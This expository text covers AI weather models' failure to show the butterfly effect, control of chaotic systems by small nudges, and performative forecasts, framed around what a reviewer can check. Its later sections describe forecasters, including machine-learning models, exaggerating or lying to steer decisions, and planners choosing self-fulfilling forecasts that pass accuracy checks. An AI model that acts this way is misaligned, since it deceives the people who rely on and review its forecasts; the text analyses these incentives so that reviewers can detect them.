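The 30-day result also depends on whether small errors grow in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models with the usual uncertainty in the starting state reduced to a thousandth. In their most detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences between runs then grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models consistently reproduced this growth. In some, including Pangu-Weather, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones, which would mean that better measurements could extend the forecast horizon indefinitely.

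In other AI models, tiny differences did grow quickly at first, but because of rounding and other numerical errors. GraphCast appeared to have a predictability limit of about 15 days on a graphics processor and about 17 on an ordinary one, compared with 12 to 13 days for the physics-based model by the same measure. All the runs started from a single date, although they covered the whole globe and many kinds of weather. Chen and colleagues, who used the same date, found that four AI models designed to produce ensembles also had trouble with the fast early growth of small errors.

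In a second odd result, from August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Its predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that ran forwards. Predicting backwards this far should be close to impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and a calculation that reverses them has to magnify every small error. Physics-based models run backwards soon become unstable.

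They trace both oddities to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast motions. Their evidence comes from Lorenz 96, the system of slow and fast variables from the last section. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to run forwards and half backwards, and varied only the data. Networks trained on just the slow variables, at widely spaced times, could predict the past and lacked the butterfly effect. When the data included the fast variables and the times were close together, the backward predictions blew up and tiny disturbances grew explosively, as they do in the true system. Selz and Craig had suggested that the cause was errors in the reconstructed weather used for training. The Lorenz 96 data have no such errors, but the butterfly effect still disappeared when the data were coarse.

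Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison because its makers trained separate versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, small disturbances began to grow rapidly, and the length of the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This result is harder to interpret, partly because the one-hour version takes 24 steps to cover each day instead of one, and every step adds some error. Pangu-Weather's makers intended the one-hour version only to fill the gaps between longer steps. It also produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

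Lorenz 96 has the butterfly effect, but networks trained on coarse data from it failed to show it. One would therefore expect GraphCast to lack the effect whether or not the atmosphere has it. Its absence does little to support Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that AI models may lack fast early error growth because small motions in the real atmosphere affect large ones only weakly. For now the physics-based twin experiments remain the better evidence in the dispute about the two-week limit. They favour a limit of roughly two to three weeks for the weather of a particular day, though this is less secure than it looked when every model agreed on it.

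### Judging a small intervention

The AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does little harm to forecasts. The uncertainty in a forecast's starting state is about a thousand times larger than the disturbances Selz and Craig tested, and errors as large as that uncertainty grow at realistic rates in the models. For the same reason, a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model responds correctly to tiny disturbances.

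That becomes a problem when someone wants to predict the effects of a small action. Suppose a company proposes to weaken a storm by warming a small patch of air, and a reviewer checks for side effects by running a model with and without the warming. In the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, the difference between the runs might stay small for days, and the reviewer might conclude that the warming has no side effects. In a detailed physics-based model, the same warming could change the positions of clouds within hours and the weather on other continents within two weeks. The company could be misled in the same way if it used Pangu-Weather to design the intervention.

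A reviewer can test for this without knowing what the weather will do. The reviewer can shrink the disturbance repeatedly and check whether the difference between the runs starts to grow faster, as it does in physics-based models. Repeating the runs on a different type of processor can also help, as it exposed the numerical noise in GraphCast. The reviewer can also map where the differences first appear, since in physics-based simulations they begin in areas of rain. Another test is to try the plan in a model that the planner did not use. This is most informative if the second model had different training data, because two networks trained on ERA5 could make the same errors.

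## Steering a chaotic system with small interventions

In about 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann predicted: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson answered in 1985 that this was a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system only leads to another chaotic motion. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote both men and describe Dyson's view as the traditional wisdom until 1990, when three researchers at the University of Maryland found a way to do what von Neumann had predicted. Small errors grow rapidly in a chaotic system, which ruins forecasts but also lets a small, well-timed push have a large effect. A planner can use a series of such pushes to keep the system in a chosen state for much longer than anyone can forecast its behavior. But each push depends on a measurement made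 after the reviewer approves the plan.

### Holding an unstable state

Under the doubling-and-folding rule from the section on chaotic systems, for example, a sequence that starts at exactly two-thirds stays there, because two-thirds doubles to four-thirds, and subtracting four-thirds from 2 gives two-thirds again. A sequence that starts slightly to one side soon wanders over the whole range.

Suppose a controller may add or subtract up to 0.01 at each step. It does nothing until the sequence comes within 0.005 of two-thirds, so it doesn't need to predict when that will happen. The sequence spends equal time in every part of its range, so it comes this close about once in 100 steps. The next step doubles the distance from two-thirds to at most 0.01, which the controller can cancel. After that, it only has to cancel small disturbances.

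Two-thirds is a fixed point, the simplest kind of unstable periodic orbit, which is a motion that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits among the states it keeps visiting, and sooner or later it comes close to each of them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, point out that a planner can therefore choose whichever orbit works best and switch to another later. In a non-chaotic system, a small adjustment usually changes the motion only slightly, and a very different motion requires a large adjustment.

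### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

Their method works for systems with several variables, even if the controller can make only small adjustments to one parameter, such as the strength of a magnetic field. It doesn't require the system's equations. The controller records the state once per cycle, which turns a continuous motion into a sequence of points. Near a typical fixed point of this sequence, deviations shrink along a stable direction and grow along an unstable one. Dubé and Després compare the task to bringing a ball to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle from the front or the back but falls off at the sides, so the controller only has to correct its sideways motion.

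Changing the parameter moves the fixed point a little. The controller chooses the change so that the next state falls on the stable direction of the original fixed point, and the system then approaches that point by itself. Let $\delta x_n$ be the deviation of the current state from the fixed point, and let $g$ be the shift in the fixed point per unit change in the parameter. Let $\lambda_u$ be the factor by which unstable deviations grow at each step, and let $f_u$ be a vector that picks out the unstable part of a deviation. If the controller changes the parameter by $\delta p_n$, deviations from the shifted fixed point grow by the same factor:

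$$f_u\cdot(\delta x_{n+1}-g\,\delta p_n)=\lambda_u\,f_u\cdot(\delta x_n-g\,\delta p_n).$$

The next state lies on the stable direction if $f_u\cdot\delta x_{n+1}=0$, which gives the control formula:

$$\delta p_n=\frac{\lambda_u}{\lambda_u-1}\,\frac{f_u\cdot\delta x_n}{f_u\cdot g}.$$

If the formula calls for a change larger than the permitted maximum, the controller leaves the parameter alone and waits.

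Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos with two variables:

$$x_{n+1}=A-x_n^2+0.3\,y_n,\qquad y_{n+1}=x_n.$$

The parameter $A$ is normally 1.4, and the controller may change it slightly. The fixed point is at $x=y\approx0.884$. At each step, unstable deviations grow by a factor of about 1.92 and change sign, so $\lambda_u\approx-1.92$, while stable ones shrink to 0.156 of their size. With these numbers the control formula becomes

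$$\delta A\approx1.92\,(\delta x-0.156\,\delta y).$$

Suppose $x$ is 0.01 too high and $y$ is exactly right. The controller raises $A$ by 0.019 for one step. Two steps later $x$ is about 0.0002 too high, whereas without any correction it would have been 0.034 too high. The second correction is about a hundredth the size of the first.

### Smaller nudges, longer waits

Ott and colleagues showed that the average wait $\langle\tau\rangle$ before the controller can catch the system grows as a power of one over the largest permitted nudge $\delta_{\max}$:

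$$\langle\tau\rangle\propto\left(\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac12\,\frac{\ln|\lambda_u|}{\ln(1/|\lambda_s|)},$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the factor for stable deviations. Under the doubling-and-folding rule, which has no stable direction, $\gamma$ is simply 1, so cutting the permitted nudge tenfold lengthens the average wait from 100 steps to 1,000. For the Hénon map $\gamma$ is about 1.18. The same cut makes the wait 15 times as long, and a hundredfold cut makes it about 225 times as long. The wait grows faster there because the formula is only accurate close to the fixed point, and a state that is too far away along the stable direction can slip past. In simulations from 128 random starting states, the average waits followed this trend with some scatter. Individual waits vary a lot, and about one in 20 lasts more than three times the average.

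A controller can shorten the wait for a chaotic system to reach a target by nudging it towards the target while it is still far away. This technique is called targeting. In one example from *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), it cut the typical wait from $10^{10}$ time units to about 10. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues demonstrated targeting in a laboratory in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992).

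Noise occasionally makes a controlled system escape. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains that a random kick can carry the state so far from the fixed point that the largest permitted nudge can't bring it back. The system then behaves chaotically until it happens to return close enough for the controller to work again. If the kicks follow a bell curve and the controller can correct any kick of up to four standard deviations, the paper's formula gives an escape about once every 16,000 steps. Cutting the largest nudge by a quarter lowers that limit to three standard deviations, and the system escapes about every 370 steps. In the Hénon map, the wait after each escape also becomes about 40 per cent longer. A reviewer who insists on gentler nudges as a precaution may therefore make the system escape about 40 times as often.

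### A metal ribbon and a comet

William Ditto and colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory later in 1990. Boccaletti and colleagues describe the apparatus, a thin metal ribbon 10 centimetres long, clamped upright at its base, whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. A field oscillating 0.85 times a second made the ribbon sway chaotically. The experimenters had no equations for the ribbon, so they estimated the numbers in the control formula from 2,350 measurements of its position, one per cycle. By adjusting a second, steady field by no more than 9 per cent, they kept the ribbon repeating the same motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. They could also make the ribbon repeat its motion every two cycles instead of every one.

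NASA had already made use of sensitivity to small pushes in spaceflight. In 1978 it put the spacecraft ISEE-3 into orbit around a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun, to monitor the solar wind. This orbit is unstable, and critics later said that Robert Farquhar, who had promoted the mission, wasted fuel by holding the spacecraft so tightly to it. According to Dunham, Folta and colleagues (2021), in *The Third International Sun-Earth Explorer, the First Halo Orbiter*, he replied that nobody had flown such a mission before, so he had chosen a method that was very likely to cancel the unstable part of the motion. Farquhar also realised that very small burns could send the spacecraft from this orbit to entirely different destinations.

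ISEE-3 left its orbit on 10 June 1982 and flew past the Moon five times, the last time 119 kilometres above the surface. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. Astronautix's *ISEE 3* lists fifteen burns between the original orbit and the escape from the Earth and Moon, only four of them planned, while HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* gives a total of 37. By Astronautix's count, eleven burns were unplanned, so a reviewer in June 1982 could not have checked every burn in advance. But the reviewer could have checked how accurately NASA could track the spacecraft and how much fuel it had for corrections. The forces on a spacecraft are also few and well understood, which makes it much easier to steer than the weather.

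### Steering with noisy observations

A weather controller would have to act on incomplete and inaccurate observations. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a test that includes this difficulty. One run of a model stands in for nature. The controller receives only observations of that run, with random errors, and uses them to estimate the run's state, make forecasts and choose nudges. The experimenters then apply the nudges to the "nature" run and observe the effect.

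The experiment used Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid, which circulates in one direction for a while and then reverses. The controller tried to prevent these reversals. Every eight time steps, it received new observations and made three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any of the three showed a reversal, the controller used the difference between that forecast and one without a reversal to set the direction of a small nudge, applied at each step until the next observations. Nudges in random directions did not prevent the reversals.

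Each test lasted 8,000 steps, or about 107 turns of the fluid, while the most successful forecasts extended only four turns ahead. With nudges about 2 per cent as large as the typical observation error, the controller prevented every reversal in 39 of 40 tests. Control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than two and a half turns, probably because a reversal takes about 2.3 turns to develop. When the nudges were a third smaller, only 2 of the 40 tests succeeded, and when they were about 17 times larger, only 21 did.

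Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used the same approach to avoid extreme events in a larger model while observing only part of the system. But these models are far simpler than the atmosphere, and Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024) note in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* that nobody has yet controlled severe weather in the real world. They calculated which small changes in starting temperature or humidity would reduce the rain from a simulated storm. They assumed that the effect of each change is proportional to its size, which holds only for small changes over short periods. Their method came close to a target of 10 per cent less rain everywhere, but was less accurate for a target of 20 per cent.

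### A simulated cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, ran a control simulation experiment using a detailed weather model of an idealized cyclone over a square of ocean 2,000 kilometres wide. They aimed to weaken the storm, raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Every hour for three days, the controller estimated the storm's state from noisy observations, made 100 one-hour forecasts and calculated where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air.

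The most effective places for the nudges were about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. Drier air there weakened the tall clouds around the eye and reduced the heat they released, which slowed the winds. The controller was not programmed with this mechanism; it found the places from differences between the forecasts. Sawada and colleagues then limited the nudges to fewer and fewer places. The storm still weakened by a similar amount, though it took longer to respond. But the method failed under the strictest of their six limits, where the clouds around the eye did not consistently weaken.

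In the successful runs with tight limits, each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study had concluded that weakening a cyclone by cooling the ocean would require an area of about 100,000 square kilometres. The interventions are small compared with the storm, but they removed about 0.5 grams of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, which comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues equate this to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 per cent. Films spread on the water have reduced evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work in a real ocean or what environmental harm they might do. Moving the operation to a new place every hour would also be difficult.

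Sawada and colleagues say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. They did not measure how often the method succeeds, and a real controller would face harder conditions. Their simulated instruments measured wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres with very small errors, and the same model both simulated the storm and forecast it for the controller.

### Checking the rule instead of the nudges

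Nobody could list the nudges for any of these systems in advance, as an open-loop plan requires, because they depend on when the system first comes near the fixed point and on every random kick after that. In the Hénon map, small errors grow by about 50% per step on average, so someone who knows the state to one part in a million loses track of it after about 33 steps.

The rule that produces the nudges is a closed-loop plan, and a reviewer can check it with much less precise knowledge. The rule for the Hénon map multiplies the unstable deviation by 1.92. If a controller uses another number $k$, each step multiplies the deviation by $k-1.92$, so small deviations shrink for any $k$ between 0.92 and 2.92. The planner's estimate could therefore be off by 50% and the rule would still work, provided that the other numbers are about right. A reviewer can also estimate the numbers independently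 from a record of the system's behaviour. *Controlling Chaos*, a chapter of Caltech lecture notes, explains how to find the times when the state came near the fixed point and fit a straight-line relation between each state and the next.

The reviewer also needs to check the sensors and the controller's speed. In the ribbon experiment, calculating and applying each correction took about a thousandth as long as one swing. If the corrections had arrived a whole swing late, the deviation would already have grown.

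Limits on when and how strongly a controller may act are easy to state in advance. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) describes a controller with both limits, for a simple model of the atmosphere with seasons and random noise. One version acts only when the estimated danger of entering an extreme state passes a set threshold, and no nudge may exceed a fixed size. A reviewer can test such a rule in thousands of simulations and count the failures. The tests should hide the true state from the controller, as Miyoshi and Sun's did. Sawada and colleagues criticise earlier studies of storm control for treating one simulation as the truth well beyond the period anyone could have predicted.

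These checks also have to cover the periods when the system is out of control. A ribbon that sways chaotically for a few minutes does no harm, but a low average rate of escapes may not be good enough for a system in which a single escape would be a disaster.

Limiting the size of the nudges does not limit their effects. A few small burns sent ISEE-3 to a comet instead of leaving it near the Earth. Small nudges mostly select among things the system could have done anyway. Miyoshi and Sun see this as a safeguard, since they want to keep the weather within its natural variability and avoid permanent changes. But natural variability includes floods and hurricanes, and nudges that move heavy rain away from one valley may bring it to another. Miyoshi and Sun say that any real use would need an assessment of every potential impact, as well as social, ethical and legal agreement.

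### Finding out what an intervention did

On 16 September 1961 an aircraft released silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft then measured a loss of energy in the winds there. But hurricanes often weaken naturally, and without an identical unseeded storm for comparison, nobody could tell whether the seeding had caused the loss. The United States tried this kind of seeding for two more decades in Project STORMFURY without confirming a robust effect, as Sawada and colleagues recount.

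Identifying what an intervention caused requires knowing what would have happened without it. In a chaotic system, that means forecasting the undisturbed system, which is possible only up to a certain horizon. Within that horizon, investigators can detect an effect only if it is larger than the forecast's error. Beyond it, they can't say what the undisturbed system would have done. If someone nudges a distant storm and a valley floods three weeks later, the flood may well have depended on the nudge, and on countless other small disturbances in the same week as the nudge, but nobody can show whether it did.

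Experiments on many storms can reveal the average effect of a treatment. If the treatment weakens storms by half the standard deviation of their natural variation, investigators need about 126 storms, half of them chosen at random for treatment, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The Atlantic has about seven hurricanes a year, so this would take about 18 years even if every one were suitable. The experiment still could not establish whether the treatment caused the flooding of a particular house.

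Even in a simulation, judging nudges one at a time can be misleading. Miyoshi and Sun knew the true future of their simulated fluid, so they could sort the nudges into those that prevented a reversal, those that responded to false alarms, and those that seemed to fail because the fluid still reversed in the forecast period. When the nudges were small, leaving out the false alarms made little difference, but leaving out the apparent failures made control much less successful, because the effects of those nudges accumulated. When the nudges were large, leaving out both kinds improved control. An inspector of a real system could not sort the nudges this way, but could still compare the controller's log with the approved rule to see whether each nudge followed from the observations and forecasts available at the time.

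## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasting a storm doesn't change its course, but forecasting an election or a bank run can change the outcome, because the people involved can read the forecast and change their minds. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false, and economists have since worked out in which cases he was right.

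### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees London on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and his enemy Professor Moriarty follows in a faster train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), Morgenstern concludes that this chain of reasoning can never be ended by knowledge, only by an arbitrary decision, which the other man would then have to foresee.

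In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann showed that Holmes should choose his station at random. With the payoffs they assumed, he gets off at Canterbury with a probability of 60 per cent. Moriarty would gain nothing from knowing that figure, because his prospects would be equally good at either station. A forecast of Holmes's move can therefore stay correct after publication only if it gives probabilities rather than naming the station.

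### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Many public forecasts are about a quantity, which leaves more room for adjustment than a choice between two stations. Suppose a candidate would win 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every point above 50 in a published forecast, she loses 0.2 points, because some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need their votes. A pollster who publishes 62 will be wrong, because the candidate will get 59.6, but a forecast of 60 will be correct, because publishing it lowers her share by 2 points.

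Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, proved that under broad conditions there is a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Let $P$ be the published forecast and $R(P)$ the outcome that follows from publishing it. The forecast is correct if $R(P)=P$. Suppose that the quantity must lie between 0 and 100, and that $R$ is continuous, so the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The difference $R(P)-P$ is then at least zero when $P=0$ and at most zero when $P=100$, because the outcome can't fall outside that range. Since the difference also changes continuously, it must equal zero for some $P$ in the range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many crops.

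The proof does not give the number the forecaster should publish. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that finding that number requires knowing the whole function $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly to polls, the right number to publish would be 60.9.

There may also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers looking for the emptier of two roads are hermits, and depositors worried about a run on their bank are trackers. In a group of only trackers, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so a correct forecast of a bank run is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the bank.

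### When no single forecast is right

The mathematician Karl Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers, and that mathematics alone can't establish facts about elections. The first objection matters little in a large electorate, because rounding a smooth response to whole votes puts the forecast off by about one vote. It matters much more when a few people decide. If one committee member has the casting vote and always defies the newspapers, no newspaper can correctly predict the result. The second objection is right but does little to weaken the theorem, which only shows what follows if the response is continuous. Whether voters respond that way has to be established by observation.

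Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of people trading under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Forecasters usually want to use all the data they can get, so this restriction is a problem for them. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts at least one correct forecast exists. The two positions are compatible, but a reviewer can't assume that a correct forecast exists for a particular plan.

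A forecaster can get round a jump in the response by randomising, as Holmes does. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 per cent and a very slightly higher figure will be right on average.

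Perdomo proves that forecasters can find forecasts like these efficiently, however erratically people respond, as long as the outcome stays within fixed bounds and the pattern of response does not change. One method is to look, before each new forecast, for a number at which past errors in similar cases cancel out. The remaining average error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many cases. The method might therefore suit a school district that forecasts whether each of thousands of pupils will graduate, but it offers little to someone reviewing a single dam.

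Forecasts that are right on average can also be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example they stay around 50 per cent, and the event remains about as uncertain as a coin toss. A flat forecast that the event will not happen would lower its chance to 1 per cent, and so would be right 99 times in 100.

### Learning from the last forecast

Few organisations try to calculate how people will respond to their forecasts. Most make a forecast, observe the outcome and then update the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this process for machine-learning models. In its main example, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative, a word philosophers use for statements like "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one. Sociologists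 had already applied the word to option-pricing models that moved market prices.

Their framework rests on a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$. For each model, described by its parameters $\theta$, the map gives the distribution of cases that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that it helps to produce:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

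where $Z$ is a case and $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on it. Retraining means choosing the model that would have done best on the cases produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model again.

Suppose, for example, that the forecast is a single number $\theta$ and the outcome is $10+b\theta$. Retraining means publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. A correct forecast satisfies $\theta=10+b\theta$, so it is $10/(1-b)$, which is 20 for $b=0.5$ and 4 for $b=-1.5$. A negative $b$ could describe the price of a crop, because farmers plant more when they hear that the price will be high, and the larger crop lowers the price.

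| Forecast | $b=0.5$ (correct: 20) | $b=-1.5$ (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 3rd | 16.25 | 6.25 |
| 4th | 18.13 | 0.63 |
| 5th | 19.06 | 9.06 |

The error halves each time when $b=0.5$, but when $b=-1.5$ it grows by half and changes sign each time, even though the forecaster started only 1 away from the correct answer. If $b$ were 1 and the outcome had no upper limit, the outcome would always be 10 more than the forecast, so no correct forecast would exist.

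Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the distribution of cases can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$, which in the example means $b$ must lie between −1 and 1. When the condition doesn't hold, retraining can fail to converge.

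A forecaster can sometimes fix this by correcting only part of the last error. With $b=-1.5$, moving halfway from each forecast to the outcome gives forecasts of 5, then 3.75, then 4.06. In Palacio-Vera's model of hermits, the system swings back and forth forever if the hermits fully correct their expectations after each error, but settles down if they correct them only partly. When forecasts and outcomes swing more and more widely, a reviewer should check how the forecaster updates before concluding that the system can't be forecast.

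### Accuracy by steering

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it may differ from the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the event then happens 75 per cent of the time. If the forecaster says 83 per cent, the event happens only 77 per cent of the time. Yet the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because an event is easier to forecast when its probability is further from 50 per cent, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains by exaggerating.

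Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer can check whether a model is stable from the data it produces, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing what every other possible model would have caused. The survey classifies methods by how much the model's owner knows about the distribution map. An owner who knows it well enough to simulate people's responses can retrain many times in the simulation before using the model on anyone. Others have to estimate the map from samples, which adds errors. The survey also covers newer versions of the theory in which people's responses can depend on earlier models. The original version assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, which is doubtful if earlier forecasts have made them suspicious.

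*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey posted in January 2026 that covers 84 works, proposes rating each model by how strongly its predictions affect outcomes and how serious the consequences are. It compares two hospital models. The first flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, the hospital gives them extra care, and they stay well. The second predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Judged on accuracy alone, the first model looks worse because the patients it flagged were not readmitted, even though it helped them and the second model may have caused a death.

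### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecaster can often avoid this problem by saying what will happen if people respond in a certain way, without predicting how they will respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) illustrate this with a simplified epidemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The government orders social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 per cent. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above 50 per cent therefore prevents the cases it predicts, while any other forecast lets them happen, so no forecast is correct. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, because that is true whatever the government does.

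Boeken and colleagues also prove when such a forecast is guaranteed to exist, for a forecaster who knows only which things can influence which. The forecast's condition has to cut every link between the forecast and the outcome. It does so if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In an epidemic, people might read the forecast and stay at home without an order, which would make "many cases without distancing orders" false. The forecaster could refer to the number of contacts between people instead of to orders. That is more reliable but less useful to a government, which can't directly set the number of contacts. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be hard to justify in practice. A policy may also change the habits on which the forecaster's estimates rest, which economists call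 the Lucas critique.

Another approach is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that did this because new public health measures would not have had time to change the numbers much. The predictability horizon of a reflexive system may depend mainly on how quickly people can react.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason to lie. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. Suppose the options are projects whose real chances of success are 50 and 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the better project, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the better project only a 20 per cent chance and the other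 its true 25 per cent, the decision-maker picks the worse project, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the better project never goes ahead.

Boeken and colleagues discuss several remedies. The manager can pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen project turns out, which removes the forecaster's reason to steer the manager towards a worse one. The manager can also choose partly at random and give more weight to scores from projects that had little chance of selection. This tests forecasts that would otherwise go untested, but the manager will sometimes have to carry out the worse project.

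### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

People's responses may also depend on things that nobody knows yet. Karl Popper used this point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories that claim to foresee the course of history. As the online economics magazine Mises Wire summarizes his argument, the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, and so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second step is plausible because anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. Popper argued that even a calculating machine could not scientifically predict its own future results.

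The main reply to Popper's argument is that people can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do, without knowing its content. In 2010, an engineer could forecast from decades of falling prices that solar panels would become cheaper, without knowing which manufacturing improvements would make them so. Someone who already knows a discovery can also predict that others will make it, as when a teacher predicts what pupils will find in an experiment. Popper's argument is convincing against a detailed forecast of all of history, but not against every forecast of one quantity over a limited period. It matters most to a reviewer when a plan depends heavily on technology. A thirty-year plan for a telephone network, drawn up in 1985, was far more exposed to new inventions than a thirty-year plan for a reservoir.

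### Publishing a verdict on a plan

A reviewer's verdict is also a public forecast. Suppose a bank submits a rescue plan that will work as long as depositors withdraw no more than 30 per cent of their money. They will withdraw 10 per cent if the regulator announces that the plan will work, and 40 per cent if it announces that the plan will fail. Either verdict comes true, so the result can't show whether the regulator judged well. The regulator also has to consider which outcome would be better. In other cases a verdict makes itself false, as when a reviewer predicts that a project will go over budget and its managers respond by controlling spending closely enough to stay within it.

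A reviewer should therefore forecast what will happen after each verdict that might be published, rather than what would happen if nobody heard of it. The regulator could also publish a conditional verdict, such as that the plan will work if withdrawals stay below 30 per cent. This remains true however depositors react, although it may affect how much they withdraw. Keeping the verdict secret prevents a reaction only until it leaks, and depositors may take a long silence as bad news.

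A planner's record of accurate forecasts also deserves some suspicion, since it usually covers only approved plans. The planner may have understated the prospects of the rejected ones, as with the manager's two projects. A reviewer can ask an independent forecaster to assess the rejected plans or, when little is at stake, occasionally approve one at random. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, a planner that understands how people will react can publish the one that leads to its preferred outcome. That forecast will pass any later accuracy check, so the reviewer needs to ask before publication what would happen if the planner published a different one.

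## Policies that change the behaviour their forecasts rely on

Keeping a forecast secret stops people from reacting to it, but they will still react to the policy once it begins. A reviewer who predicts a new policy's effects from past data usually assumes that people will keep behaving as they did under the old one. The Lucas critique from the last section is that this assumption is generally false. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, and concluded that governments could not use the leading economic models of the time to predict what a change of policy would do.

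### Lucas's argument

The models Lucas criticised were sets of equations for how much households spend, how much firms invest and how wages and prices change. He wrote them in the general form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is policy, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The numbers in $\theta$ come from past data. One of them might be the share of each extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare two policies, economists ran the model with two different paths for $x$ and the same $\theta$.

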